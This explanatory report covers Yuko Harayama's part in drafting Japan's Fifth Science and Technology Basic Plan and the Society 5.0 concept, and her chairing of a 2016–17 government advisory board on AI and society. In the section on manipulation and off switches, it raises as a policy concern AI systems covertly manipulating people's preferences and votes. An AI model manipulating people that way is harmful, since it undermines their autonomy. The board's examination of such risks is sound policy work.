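# Yuko Harayama on Society 5.0 and Japan's Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan

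## Harayama and the drafting of the Fifth Basic Plan, 2013 to January 2016

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for the society it wants science and technology to create after the hunting, agrarian, industrial and information societies. The name entered national policy through the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 22 January 2016 for the fiscal years 2016 to 2020. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a Cabinet Office body under the prime minister, drew up the plan during 2015. The economist Yuko Harayama was then one of the council's two full-time members. She later explained the idea in talks and interviews, and she chaired the government's first advisory board on AI and human society.

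Harayama took a degree in mathematics at Besançon, France, in 1973 and one in education at the University of Geneva in 1988, followed by Geneva doctorates in education (1996) and economics (1997). These dates come from *Lab management and a career straddling the field and national borders*, an oral history from RIKEN, the research institute where she was later an executive director. She taught political economy at Geneva, held a fellowship at a Japanese economic policy institute, and then spent ten years as professor of science and technology policy at Tohoku University's engineering school, according to RD20's conference biography, *原山 優子*. From 2006 she also sat on the council's predecessor, the Council for Science and Technology Policy. She was deputy director of the OECD's science, technology and industry directorate from 2010 to 2012, then joined the council full-time in March 2013 and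 stayed for five years.

Harayama's years at the OECD influenced how she saw the plan. In *Society 5.0がめざすのは，人間中心の新しい社会* (2017), an interview in Hitachi's journal *Hitachi Hyoron*, she said the world trends she had watched while working on the plan were fundamental change in society and the innovation that causes it. She named the OECD, with its 2010 innovation strategy, as one of those that had set this off.

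### The council and the Basic Plan system

Japan's Science and Technology Basic Law of 1995 requires the government to have a Basic Plan. Article 9, which the education and science ministry (MEXT) reprints in its *附属資料*, requires the government to submit the plan to the council before adopting it, to publish a summary, and to revise the plan when necessary. The article does not set the plan's length, so the five-year cycle is a matter of practice. The law also requires the government to try each year to budget for the plan, as far as the state's finances allow.

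*大変革時代における科学技術イノベーション政策*, a slide deck by a Cabinet Office official (Nakanishi, 2016), lists planned and actual government spending for each of the first four plans.

| Plan | Fiscal years | Main emphasis | Target (trillion yen) | Spent (trillion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1996–2000 | More public money, 10,000 postdoctoral posts | 17 | 17.6 |
| Second | 2001–2005 | Priority fields such as life sciences and information technology | 24 | 21.1 |
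| Third | 2006–2010 | Selected technologies within those fields | 25 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 2011–2015 | Social problems in place of technology fields | 25 | 22.8 |

In March 2016, the prime minister and other ministers held seven seats on the council that deliberates on these plans, and outside experts held eight. The experts included the chairman of Toyota, the president of Sumitomo Chemical and the president of the Science Council of Japan. The prime minister appoints the experts with the consent of both houses of parliament, for renewable three-year terms. Kyuma (2017), in *我が国の科学技術イノベーション戦略*, writes that the council advises on basic policy and on the allocation of budgets and people, evaluates large research projects, and may offer the prime minister opinions without being asked.

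Kazuo Kyuma was the other full-time member. Six of the experts also held a company or university post, while the official's slides list only former jobs for Kyuma and Harayama, his at Mitsubishi Electric and hers at Tohoku. Harayama sat on the panel that drafted the plan, and after it took effect she chaired a separate panel on carrying out innovation policy.

### From the panel to the Cabinet

The fifth plan was the council's first under its new name. A 2014 change in the law had added "innovation" to the council's name and given the Cabinet Office the work of preparing and promoting the Basic Plan. The education ministry's own advisory committee still produced an interim report in January 2015 and a final one in September, both meant to inform the plan (Maeda 2016, *第5期科学技術基本計画に見る科学技術情報*).

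An expert panel under the council did the drafting. It had a rough draft of an interim report by its seventh meeting, on 23 April 2015, and issued the report, the CSTI's *第５期科学技術基本計画に向けた中間取りまとめ* (2015), on 28 May, after nine meetings. The panel found that Japan's output of research papers had been flat since about 2000, that universities had cut the secure posts open to young researchers, and that able students were avoiding doctorates. It proposed three pillars (future industry and social change, economic and social problems, and basic research strength) and a "virtuous cycle" of people, knowledge and money.

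The May text uses the phrase "super smart society" for a society able to meet varied needs closely and efficiently, but it does not use the name "Society 5.0". The panel wrote that it was hard to give a clear picture of the future, but that it expected something that might be called a super smart society to arrive. It left open the relation between science and society, on which it promised more work, and the spending target, which it would consider in light of the state's finances.

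They took up the first of these at the tenth meeting, on 16 July, when they discussed a study group's report on innovation and society. At the eleventh meeting, on 24 September, they went through papers on future industry and social change, on economic and social problems, and on the kind of country Japan should aim to be. The thirteenth meeting was on 29 October.

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015), dated 18 December, differs from the May text in two relevant ways. It makes the virtuous cycle a fourth pillar, and it presents the super smart society as an ideal to pursue rather than a forecast, giving the name "Society 5.0" to the set of efforts meant to reach it. The Cabinet adopted the plan five weeks later. Its text closely follows the council's in the introduction and the chapters on basic concepts and the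 super smart society, so the important decisions about the name were made during the council's process, not in the last round among ministers.

Maeda, who studies policy on scientific information, found that fairly specific passages on databases, digitised papers and Japanese journals in the education ministry's reports had no counterpart in the panel's interim report or in the final plan. The finished documents reveal little about who made such decisions. Ten months after the Cabinet decision, it was still unclear why the Cabinet Office had dropped the passages, and Maeda planned to interview people who had taken part in the process.

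### Four pillars and a spending target

The first pillar, on future industry and social transformation, contains the Society 5.0 chapter and measures to fund riskier research and tolerate failure in it. Under the second pillar, the government chose thirteen policy problems, including stable food supplies, medicine for a long-lived population, cyber security and biodiversity, and committed to following each from research to use.

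The third pillar responds to the gloomy diagnosis of May. According to the official's slides, the state's core grants to national universities fell by 137 billion yen over ten years. At the main research universities, between the 2007 and 2013 fiscal years, permanent posts held by people under 45 fell by about 2,100, while fixed-term posts for those aged 30 to 44 rose by about 3,300. The plan therefore aimed to increase the number of young university teachers by 10%, to bring women to 30% of new research hires in the natural sciences, and to raise the share of Japanese papers that rank among the world's most cited tenth to 10%.

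The fourth pillar concerned movement between institutions. Its targets were a 20% rise in the number of researchers changing sector and a 50% rise in the funding universities and national research institutes receive from companies for joint research.

The CSTI's official outline, *第５期科学技術基本計画の概要*, sets two spending targets. Public and private research spending together should reach at least 4% of GDP, and government spending alone should reach 1%. The government put the second target at about 26 trillion yen over five years, assuming average nominal growth of 3.3%. If growth were slower, it could meet the target while spending less. The government made the 1% target subject to its plan for repairing the public finances. The second, third and fourth plans had also based their targets on 1% of GDP, and the government had missed all three.

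### The account by Harayama and Takegami

*The 5th Japan's Science and Technology Basic Plan Summary* (Harayama and Takegami, 2016), a short article in a Japanese planning journal written soon after the process ended, outlines how the council prepared the plan and what Harayama and Takegami took to be its character. They stress twenty years of experience with earlier plans and the prospect of "an era of drastic change", and write that preparedness and a forward-looking approach were key in shaping the plan. They call the first pillar "Preparing for major change", which is more cautious than the council's own wording about creating new value.

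Harayama's slides for a January 2017 lecture, *「Society 5.0」にみる我が国の未来社会像* (Harayama, 2017), help clarify what she meant by preparing. Under that heading, they list a base of knowledge and people, learning from social experiments, creativity, collaboration across existing boundaries, and society's acceptance of difference. None of these depends on correctly predicting which technology will succeed. The approach fits the plan, whose drafters combined foresight and strategy with diversity and flexibility, including the latter two to deal with changes nobody foresees.

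The article's other theme is participation. The two write that because science and innovation can transform industry and society, working with government, academia, industry and citizens "became imperative from conception to implementation". Industry did take part in the conception, since Takeshi Uchiyamada of Toyota and Hiroaki Nakanishi of Hitachi (no relation to the official of the same surname whose slides are cited in this report) both sat on the drafting panel. The citizens' role is less clear. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation described them mainly as people who would help carry out the plan, and the panel's interim report called for more occasions in future on which scientists and the public could talk as equals. The article is better evidence of what Harayama thought the process should be than of how far the public shaped the text.

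### Who named Society 5.0

The introduction to *Society 5.0*, a Slovenia Times interview from about two years after Harayama left government, calls her "one of the initiators of Society 5.0". In the interview, she says that she chaired the committee preparing the plan in 2015, and she contrasts its work with the traditional method of identifying key technologies for the next five years. The contrast holds for the second and third plans but less well for the fourth, which had already turned from technology fields to social problems.

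Harayama's statement that she chaired the panel is plausible, but the only evidence for it is her own word. She attended the panel on 23 April, 16 July and 24 September 2015, and the attendance lists (CSTI, 2015, for April; CSTI, 2015, for July; CSTI, 2015, for September) place her first among the members, ahead of Kyuma. However, the lists give everyone on the panel the title "member" and mark nobody as chair. Minutes from the Cabinet Office (2016) name her as chair, in April 2016, of the panel on carrying out innovation policy, which met after the plan had begun. This shows that she later held a similar post but doesn't confirm that she chaired the earlier panel.

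Chairing a panel would not make Harayama the author of the name "Society 5.0". The two reports place the name's first appearance after 28 May 2015 and no later than 18 December. Harayama and Hitachi's Nakanishi both attended the meeting on 24 September, when the chapter that later included the name was on the agenda. The agenda does not record whether anyone used the name that afternoon, or what either of them said.

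Nakanishi's name comes up because of a dialogue, published after the plan, with Makoto Gonokami, then president of the University of Tokyo and another member of the drafting panel. Gonokami recalled that "we decided" Society 5.0 should be a key term, and told Nakanishi that it had caught on largely thanks to him. Nakanishi replied that this was too much credit. Gonokami was praising him for spreading the term, not for inventing it. The two had worked further on the idea in a government growth council set up in September 2016, when the name was already in the plan.

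Harayama also helped spread the idea of Society 5.0 abroad. She told The Slovenia Times that she had tried it out at international meetings, including those of the G7 and G20, around its launch in 2016 and even earlier. She said a German colleague who promoted Industry 4.0, Germany's programme for networked manufacturing, had been comfortable with the idea. If she remembers the dates correctly, she was presenting it abroad before the Cabinet adopted it.

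Who coined the name remains unknown. The council explained the number in a footnote without crediting anyone, and neither Harayama nor Gonokami named a person in their later accounts. Harayama was a full-time council member who took part in the drafting through 2015, so "one of the initiators" is a fair description of her. The evidence does not show that she invented Society 5.0, and she does not call it her invention in the interview.

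## How Harayama explained Society 5.0, 2016 to 2017

Harayama explained Society 5.0 mainly in a talk to foreign journalists and diplomats in July 2016, a lecture in January 2017 and an interview in Hitachi's company journal, also in 2017. She gave the talk at the Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ) on 6 July, in Japanese with an English interpreter. FPCJ's *GDP of 600 Trillion yen* (2016) reports an audience of 31, including 12 journalists and 17 embassy representatives.

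Her slides, *600 Trillion Yen GDP Target* (Harayama, 2016), begin by placing Society 5.0 within a strategy to raise Japan's GDP to 600 trillion yen. They then turn to labour productivity and the working-age population, which she labelled "the limiting factor". The Basic Plan first appears on the sixteenth slide.

### Four earlier societies

The council had explained the number in "Society 5.0" in a single footnote. Harayama expanded on the footnote and argued that the fifth society should combine what was worth keeping from each earlier kind.

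| Society | Beginning | Main features | Harayama's lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | With humankind | Life in symbiosis with nature | Sustainability |
| Agrarian | About 13,000 BC | Organised groups, later nation states | Inclusiveness |
| Industrial | End of the 18th century | Mastery of power, mass production | Efficiency |
| Information | Late 20th century | Intangible assets linked in networks | Power of intellect |

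The dates come from a chart that Hitachi Hyoron printed with the interview. The chart is based on material from Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. The features and lessons come from Harayama's slides. Her fifth society would share all four values, make full use of science and technology, have people "as the core" and involve everyone.

This history is very schematic, and the slides give no reasons for the lessons. Inclusiveness is the least obvious lesson, since the states that grew out of farming ranked people as well as bringing them together. The list works better as a choice of values than as a finding about the past. Harayama seems to have relied on it less over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Harayama, 2016), her slides for a UK–Japan meeting that November, repeats the four lessons but leaves the entry for Society 5.0 blank. In the January lecture and the Hitachi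 interview, she kept the four stages but dropped the lessons.

### What a super smart society would do

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation defined its ideal, the super smart society, as one that supplies people with the goods and services they need, when they need them and in the right amounts. Everyone would have high-quality services and a comfortable, active life, whatever their age, sex, region or language.

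Harayama used this definition in both talks and added four consequences: people living alongside robots and AI, made-to-order services, an end to inequality in services, and more opportunities for "game changers". The council's text has close equivalents of the first three. Instead of the fourth, the council hoped to let anyone become a service provider.

In her January 2017 lecture, Harayama suggested that driver assistance and self-driving cars could reduce accidents among people whose judgement is declining. Car-sharing and ride-sharing would help older people and residents of depopulated areas get about, and would help revive their communities. Drones and assisted driving would make it cheaper to move goods and passengers.

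The council's plan describes the systems behind these services. In 2015 the council had chosen eleven "systems" to develop, with transport, energy and manufacturing as the core. Engineers would first connect separate things, such as vehicles and sensors, into a system, then connect the systems to one another through a common platform. The platform would use standard data formats and interfaces and provide three-dimensional maps, satellite positioning and weather data. The council wanted to link other systems, including regional care for older people, to the core ones as soon as possible.

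Suppose an eighty-year-old woman in a mountain district no longer drives and has a clinic appointment. She has to schedule it around whatever bus still runs. If the two systems were linked, the care system could pass the appointment time to the transport system, which could check the road and the weather forecast and send a shared or self-driving car. She would get the service she needs when she needs it, despite her age and where she lives.

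The council thought it unrealistic to link every kind of system right away, so it planned to build the platform in stages. It also warned that closer links between computers and the physical world would make cyberattacks more damaging. For its later review of the Fifth Plan, the Cabinet Office surveyed the public's hopes and fears about the future it had described. Hopes and fears were about equal for self-driving transport, but fears outweighed hopes for healthcare, where the scenario was diagnosis by AI and remote surgery by robots.

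### People before technology

The Hitachi piece, often the easiest of Harayama's explanations to find, is an interview by Mayumi Fukuyama, who managed technology strategy in Hitachi's research group. It appeared in Japanese in March 2017 and in English in Hitachi Review the same year. In 2018, Fukuyama published her own article under almost the same English title in a magazine of the Japan Economic Foundation. That article repeats Harayama's stages nearly word for word and credits her under a chart, so the two women's words are easy to confuse.

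Fukuyama asked whether digitalisation was the main pillar of the super smart society. Harayama replied that it was a means, and that people had to remain the central actors. She said that technology had until then driven innovation, which in turn had driven social development. She wanted to reverse the order and begin with the kind of society in which people feel happy and find life worthwhile, which was why the name contained the word "society".

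She also had a practical reason. Nobody could predict the world five years ahead, so the planners chose to indicate a direction for society. She later gave the history behind this view in a paper with the economist René Carraz, *Japan's Innovation Systems at the Crossroads*, which contrasts two large government projects. Between 1975 and 1985, a 130 billion yen programme on integrated circuits, 22% of it public money, helped Japanese firms catch up with foreign rivals and then lead the world. In the 1980s the government backed a new kind of computer intended to break IBM's dominance, but advances in microprocessors made the project's goals obsolete before it ended. Officials can choose technologies well when their country is following others, but at the frontier there is nobody to follow.

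The reversal was less complete in the plan. The council still listed the technologies it wanted to strengthen, from sensors to AI, and called for high performance targets about ten years ahead. Its definition of Society 5.0 begins with using information technology "to its fullest". Harayama's wording sometimes kept the old order too. In a journal editorial, *An invitation to think about "Forward Movements to Work and Income"* (Harayama, 2017), she described a society with humans "at the heart", then called for changes to social institutions so that Japan could use the full potential of new technologies. She reversed the purpose of the policy, but most of its tools stayed the same.

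### A concept that would develop through use

Harayama told Fukuyama that the wording was part of the plan's starting point, and that she saw Society 5.0 as something to develop with citizens.

She compared Society 5.0 to the "national innovation system", the view that innovation comes from interactions among companies, universities and government. She said that this idea, too, had no firm shape when it entered OECD policy work in the 1990s. It moved back and forth between innovation theory and policy debate, incorporated what the older "linear model" (research leads to development, then to products) could not explain, and was well known in the field by 2017.

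The comparison is a fair defence of a loose first definition, but the two ideas have different purposes. The national innovation system describes institutions that already exist, so researchers can check it against real companies and universities. Society 5.0 is a goal that a government spends money on, and if its meaning keeps changing, it will be hard to tell whether the policy has failed.

### Ecosystems, empowerment and participation

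Harayama had already tried to change the older concept while working on the OECD's innovation strategy, when she suggested at a brainstorming meeting that the "system" should become an "ecosystem". She told Fukuyama that when a company and a university carry out a research plan together, they are doing conventional joint research. Innovation, in her view, comes from unexpected places, and people from different fields notice new things when they meet in an open setting. She therefore put more weight on loose relationships, which she called social capital, than on formal agreements.

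Harayama accepted that a roadmap makes work easier to begin and to check, but doubted that it reliably produces innovation. She thought that people in one organisation tend to have similar ideas, and that someone has to take risks without knowing whether anything will come of them. Fukuyama said that Hitachi was working in this way with three universities, but admitted that they needed more discussion before they had anything concrete to show.

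Harayama thought the most necessary reform was "empowerment", which meant giving each member of a country or organisation the ability to change it and room to use that ability. Fukuyama had remarked that opportunities might be open under Japanese law, but that it was hard to believe everyone had a chance. Harayama agreed, saying that existing frameworks had kept people with initiative from showing what they could do. She wanted a society in which people could fail and try again, and could choose different kinds of work at different times in a life that might last a hundred years. The older model of one breadwinner supporting the family was already giving way.

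Harayama wanted women, young people and older people to treat as their own the social problems that experts and officials had so far handled. She also said that companies had a social responsibility to lead, because they had the money, staff, networks and know-how. These two aims are hard to reconcile, because large companies already had seats on the council, but in the interview she named no procedure for a student or a pensioner to influence Society 5.0.

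### Where "human-centered" came from

The phrase "human-centered society", now a common definition of Society 5.0, does not appear in the Fifth Basic Plan's introduction, its chapter on basic concepts or the chapter that sets out Society 5.0. The nearest wording in those parts is that the super smart society will "bring wealth to the people". Some sources trace "human-centered society" to the plan, including *目指すべき Society 5.0 の姿*, a government paper prepared for the sixth plan.

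Harayama moved towards the phrase "human-centered" in her slides during 2016. In July she wrote "People as the core". On 29 November, at the UK–Japan meeting, she wrote "Technology-driven ➡ Human-centered" under a heading that put society "at the heart". *Hitachi Hyoron* used the Japanese equivalent in the title of its interview in March 2017. Carraz and Harayama note that the economy ministry also spoke of a "human-centred" Society 5.0 that month, when it announced its own industrial policy.

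The council added the phrase to its definition of Society 5.0 in its yearly strategy of 2 June 2017. CSTI's *諮問第15号「科学技術イノベーション総合戦略2017について」に対する答申* (2017) describes Society 5.0 as a human-centered society that achieves economic development and solves social problems together, by closely combining cyberspace and physical space. Deguchi's book chapter on the social meaning of Society 5.0 places the "original definition" in the 2017 strategy, and the strategy's wording supports this. Harayama used the phrase six months before the council adopted it, but this does not show that the council took it from her.

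### Vagueness

The most common complaint about Society 5.0 came from its supporters, who said it was too abstract. A Keidanren round table in October 2017 opened with the remark that the term was gradually spreading in Japan, but that society as a whole did not yet share a concrete image of what it would bring. In a Keidanren discussion in January 2019, Hiromichi Shinohara, chairman of the telecoms company NTT, said that people had discussed Society 5.0 in the abstract, and that most would not understand "the fusion of cyberspace and physical space". In its paper for the sixth plan, the government conceded that ordinary people found Society 5.0 hard to picture, and that few could explain from experience how it differed from Society 4.0.

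Translation made this worse. In the English interview, Harayama calls Society 5.0 "an information society built upon Society 4.0", which makes it sound like an extension of Society 4.0. In the Japanese, she says that it builds on the information society and aims for a prosperous, human-centered society. Fukuyama's 2018 article repeated the English version. Carraz and Harayama quote the plan's definition as saying that people overcome differences of "religion", where the council wrote "region".

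Harayama answered that the breadth was deliberate, because making people better off would take many different approaches. This is reasonable for a slogan meant to bring many groups together, but less helpful to an official who has to decide which project counts as Society 5.0. The transport example is more convincing than the definition because someone could check whether the car arrived. An analysis from KAS, the German political foundation that also published her paper with Carraz, described the goal of a perfectly connected, efficient and inclusive society as "almost utopian".

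### A bottom-up society announced from above

A government council chose the goal, the eleven systems and the technologies, then invited citizens to supply ideas. Harayama saw the difficulty and told Fukuyama that the environment she wanted was hard to create "through government decree". She put it more sharply in Japanese, saying that such an environment rarely works when the state provides it ready-made, and that if it is a comfortable box, people will not leave it and no innovation will happen. On the last slide of her January lecture, she asked whether government-led design had limits and who the main actors should be, and called for "policy innovation".

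Her accounts differ on how well the plan had dealt with this. In the interview, she said that the planners had made space for ideas from below. In the later paper, she and Carraz wrote that securing this space had "proven to be a big challenge". They also described Japanese innovation as still influenced by a centralised culture, with ministries and big companies at the centre of decisions.

One of the council's programmes, ImPACT, was close to what she had in mind. It funded high-risk research and gave outside managers wide powers to assemble teams, change topics during a project and raise their targets. CSTI presented it in 2017 as a model for other ministries. ImPACT reduced the government's control over research plans for professional researchers and managers, but offered little to the wider public Harayama hoped to involve.

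### Human welfare and 600 trillion yen

The title of Harayama's press talk put GDP ahead of society, and she was following government policy. The Cabinet Office's *Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management and Reform 2016* (2016) was subtitled "Road Map to a 600 Trillion Yen Economy". The Cabinet Secretariat (2016) listed Society 5.0 in its summary of a growth strategy with the same target. A year later, the next growth strategy, the Cabinet Office's *未来投資戦略 2017* (2017), had a subtitle about reforms to achieve Society 5.0.

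On her slide about why governments cared about science and innovation, Harayama put the GDP target first and listed social and global challenges under "Also". In the interview eight months later, she put happiness and a sense of worth first. She may not have changed her mind, since the audience and the questions were different. In its 2017 strategy, the council kept both aims. It promised a human-centered society and, in estimating the research budget for fiscal 2020, assumed a GDP of 600 trillion yen, 1% of which would be 6 trillion.

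Growth and welfare can support each other, and in a country with a shrinking workforce they often will. But in cases like the mountain district, a car for a few elderly passengers may do a great deal for them and very little for GDP. Harayama suggested in her slides that automation will make such services cheap enough that no choice between growth and welfare is needed. That may be true, but she did not say which aim should take priority if it isn't.

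Harayama went furthest on this question after leaving the council, writing with Carraz. They argue that Japan must reach "beyond the sole pursuit of economic growth", and warn that the digital economy envisaged in Society 5.0 may bring "dystopian technological changes", unintended scientific consequences and "creative destruction", in which new products and firms displace old ones. They want everyone involved in innovation to accept social responsibility, but do not propose a rule for deciding between growth and welfare.

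## AI in the plan and in Harayama's advisory board, 2016 to 2017

The Fifth Basic Plan presents AI as a technology to fund, in its Society 5.0 chapter, and also as a source of problems for society to settle. In a January 2017 lecture, Harayama sorted the enabling technologies the council wanted to strengthen into two groups. The group for cyberspace contains AI, cyber security, big data analysis, networks, and fast, low-power computing devices. The group for physical space includes robotics, sensors, biotechnology and new materials.

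The problems come up in Chapter 6, on science and society, where the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI) wrote that technologies such as genetic diagnosis, regenerative medicine and AI increasingly required society to make ethical and legal decisions. It also described how to make them, in a passage it later reprinted in its background slides on the advisory board. Under the plan, the government should arrange formal and informal discussions among the people concerned, and support joint research by natural scientists, social scientists and humanities scholars on a technology's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Officials should then use the results to predict benefits, costs and unintended uses, and work out the rules. In the opening chapter, the council had also written that AI, robotics, neuroscience and similar fields would affect "not only human lifestyles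 but also human existence itself".

AI became more prominent within months. On 24 May 2016 the Cabinet adopted an annual strategy that called for more work on AI as an important foundation of Society 5.0. Ministers saw the coming changes in industry and employment as a chance to make Japan more competitive. They also warned that people might use AI for unintended purposes, and assigned the council to study AI's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). When the government set up an advisory board that month, it called AI "the key" to achieving Society 5.0 in the board's statement of purpose.

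Harayama said little about this in her best-known interview. She told Hitachi Hyoron that networked devices, AI and robotics would probably generate new added value, and did not name AI again. She did not mention the advisory board either, although she had chaired it since the previous May and its report came out the same month the interview appeared in Japanese.

### The Advisory Board on AI and Human Society

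The board first met on 30 May 2016, six days after the Cabinet adopted the yearly strategy, and worked under the minister for science and technology policy. It was to consider how AI and human society should relate, so that AI research and use could develop soundly. Under its six ground rules, members would cover digitalisation connected with AI, keep to technology that existed or would exist soon, take account of developments and opinions in Japan and abroad, work from concrete cases, weigh benefits against risks, and aim for a sustainable society. In her talks, Harayama summed up the rule about existing and near-term technology as "not science fiction".

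Harayama had eleven colleagues on the board, whose fields CSTI listed in slides from November 2016. Three worked on AI, including the head of the company Preferred Networks and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. Noriko Arai, a mathematician, led a project to build a program that could pass university entrance exams. The others were three lawyers (in labour, information and intellectual property law), two economists, a philosopher of education and a researcher on science and society. Eight ministries and government offices sent observers. At the last meeting, Arai recalled that Harayama had phoned her on a Sunday afternoon and talked for about an hour. Arai said she had wondered whether such a group would ever produce anything coherent.

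The board also asked the public for its views. A web questionnaire in July 2016 drew 110 responses. From November, the national science museum Miraikan ran short workshops on the board's themes. By 20 January 2017 it had held 33, which drew 150 participants and 270 comments. Hopes and fears were about equally common. One visitor thought it would be sad to come home to the family and be met at the station by a self-driving car instead of a parent. Another worried that if AI wrote a novel to suit each reader, people would have no books in common to talk about.

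This came closer to a procedure for involving citizens than anything Harayama described in the interview. But the numbers were small, and science museum visitors are probably more interested in technology than most people. The museum's staff found that the comments largely matched what the board had already discussed.

### Four fields and six kinds of issue

The board organised its work in a matrix of four fields and six kinds of issue. The fields were mobility, manufacturing, personal services (including medicine and finance) and conversation. Members chose them because they were familiar to the public and Japanese industry was strong in them. The ethical, legal and social issues came from the ELSI tradition, which goes back to research on the human genome. The board added economic issues because of AI's effect on jobs, educational issues because of its effect on children, and research issues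 so that engineers would have something to use.

Members first described near-future services in each field, such as automated driving, credit checks or factory robots. They then wrote down the problems each service might cause, and finally read along each row for problems that several fields shared. The shared problems became the core of the board's report. The draft matrix in CSTI's November slides gives these entries for two of the services:

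| Kind of issue | Factory work, including powered exoskeletons | Mobility, including ride-sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Does a skill keep its value once a robot has learned it? | Should disability or sudden illness change the order of drop-offs? |
| Legal | Is the wearer responsible for an exoskeleton's malfunction? | How should the operator protect passengers' personal data? |
| Economic | How should society share the gains if fewer people work? | Who should pay for insurance? |
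| Educational | Workers need to learn to work with machines | People need to learn how far to trust AI |
| Social | A gap may open between those who can use AI and those who can't | Older people without smartphones may be shut out |
| Research | Robots need protection against malfunction and hacking | Systems need to keep fellow passengers' details private |

A powered exoskeleton is a wearable frame with motors that help a worker lift. The kind the board discussed moves in response to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles. Suppose a warehouse worker tenses an arm to steady himself, but the suit responds as if he were starting to lift, and its metal arm hits a colleague. The board asked whether the wearer should be held responsible for such a movement as if he had intended it. CSTI's excerpts from the discussions mention three possibilities: a deliberate crime by the user, negligence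 by the user, or a fault for which the developer is responsible.

None of these fits well. The signal shows that a muscle tensed, but not what the worker wanted to do. Liability for negligence normally requires that someone could have foreseen the harm. One point raised in the discussions was that this makes it hard to blame a developer for what an AI decided beyond human control.

The legal row also lists similar problems after a crash during automated driving, a wrong diagnosis or a mistranslation. The board concluded that society needed to divide responsibility clearly and insure against what remained uncertain. It added that not using AI could also be a risk. The excerpts compare this with HIV testing, which doctors are now expected to do before blood transfusions.

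Arai and the labour lawyer Shinya Ouchi criticised the draft's passage on insurance at the final meeting, on 20 January 2017. According to CSTI's minutes, Arai asked who would buy the insurance, since a driver cannot know what a carmaker's system has learned. She also pointed out that insurance does not settle whether it is right to sell a system that its makers know will occasionally fail. Ouchi added that the draft confused private with compulsory insurance, and civil with criminal liability. Harayama accepted that the passage was ambiguous and promised to rework it with the members, though she doubted that the technical questions had clear answers.

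The ride-sharing case concerns taxis and buses that change their routes to suit passengers' requests. Such a service could get the eighty-year-old woman in the mountain district to her clinic, but she couldn't use it if booking required a smartphone and she didn't have one. The board also saw that conventional taxis might become relatively expensive as other people switched to shared vehicles. She would then pay more because of a service meant to help people like her. A telephone booking line would solve much of the booking problem but wouldn't keep conventional taxis affordable.

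In the social row, the board linked this case with preventive medicine, where young, educated or wealthy people might use AI to become even healthier while others missed out. Both cases involved the unequal distribution of AI's benefits and costs. The draft relied heavily on teaching people to use AI. At the final meeting, Arisa Ema, the researcher on science and society, objected that its section on education seemed to be mostly about the young. She suggested including lifelong learning, and mentioned driving schools that had begun to teach experienced drivers about automated cars.

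The matrix kept the discussion concrete, but the last step lost the question that makes the exoskeleton interesting, which is what counts as an intention. The shared issue is mainly about who pays. Ouchi came close to the original question when he said the real issue was what a person must have done to be responsible at all.

### Manipulation, responsibility and off switches

Harayama presented the unfinished matrix at the UK–Japan meeting held by the Royal Society in London in November 2016. Most of the questions on her slides came from the board's drafts, but some were worded more sharply. She began with ethics, asking whether people can accept "being insidiously manipulated by AI into changing our mind, preference, and conviction". The board's October draft had suggested more mildly that influence on people's feelings and behaviour needed ethical study, especially when they did not notice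 it.

On self-driving cars, she asked whether the carmaker, the AI developer or the data supplier would be responsible for an accident. On conversational AI, she asked how far people should let it "stir up our emotions". Her last slide listed a "Question of 'Off switches'" among the limits of automated decision-making, alongside transparency, responsibility and liability, with no further explanation. The board's drafts contain related ideas, including technology to keep AI under human control, smooth handovers between person and machine, and a way to disconnect a car from its network during a cyberattack.

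Members disagreed about how new manipulation was. Matsuo and another AI researcher, Kazuo Hashimoto, pointed out that advertising already did it. Others worried about politics, and the excerpts include the risk that AI could profile people's political leanings and steer their votes.

The board was thinking partly of recommendation systems, which influence people by choosing what they see. The draft matrix in CSTI's slides describes systems that suggest purchases, careers and political activities. One of its questions is about people who believe they are acting on their own will while such a system steers them unnoticed. Another is whose happiness the "best" suggestion should serve: the individual's, a company's, the government's or humanity's. The comparison with advertising is limited here because people can usually recognise an advertisement.

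### The report of March 2017

CSTI's copy of the board's final report is dated 24 March 2017. The main text is about twenty pages long, and the officials who drafted it wanted anyone to be able to read it in an hour or two. They mostly wrote "AI technologies", to show they meant existing techniques and not a thinking machine. They gave three reasons for treating these techniques differently from earlier ones: AI could replace work thought to need intelligence, it was developing very fast, and people often could not tell whether a service contained it.

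Comments from the final meeting changed the text. Ouchi had complained that the draft covered employment under economics, moved to social issues, and then returned to employment under education. In the final version, education comes directly after economics. Fumio Shimpo, the specialist in information law, had asked for privacy to appear beside the protection of personal data, and the final heading uses the wording he proposed.

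The board raised questions for others to answer. In its draft conclusion, it compared this approach to steering AI rather than braking it. The economist Masazumi Wakatabe wanted at least a few agreed recommendations, particularly on jobs. Harayama replied that it was difficult to make specific proposals to ministries at that stage, and offered to point out where several policies had to work together. Shimpo thought the modest aim suited an informal advisory group, and wanted the board to describe its report as a starting point. The education ministry was already funding some of the research that Chapter 6 had called for. From 67 proposals, it had chosen eleven projects, including one led by Ema and one led by Shimpo. There were no government-wide principles for AI until 2019.

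The main topic the board left out was deliberate misuse. At the start, Ema had raised "dual use", the use of one technology for both peaceful and harmful ends. Matsuo observed in January that security experts begin by assuming an attacker, but that the board had never decided whether to assume bad intentions, and that this had blurred its discussions. Harayama agreed that the board should have discussed misuse but said it could not cover it this time.

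### Whether AI will surpass humans

The board's report has a two-page section, set apart from the main text, titled "Will AI surpass humans?" An official explained at the final meeting that some people were worried about general-purpose AI and superintelligence, so the board had collected expert opinion on them. In the draft, the board judged superintelligence very unlikely to emerge from extensions of existing techniques such as machine learning, and did not expect it for several decades. The board noted that researchers and institutions abroad had taken the same position. This was a collective view, and the minutes do not record Harayama's own.

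According to another argument in the discussion excerpts, intentions come from people, and AI efficiently pursues whatever purpose they give it. The most important question is therefore what purpose to choose, and once people have settled that, AI should not run out of control. Arai added that the techniques of the time only looked intelligent. Although her exam program had reached the level of well-known private universities, she described it as a machine without understanding.

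The board ended its draft by arguing that realistic discussion, based on an accurate grasp of the technology, could exist alongside discussion that always assumes the worst, however unlikely, and that people should work out how the two relate. The excerpts also include a scenario in which terrorists use an AI to wreck the world economy, with the comment that it might not be mere science fiction.

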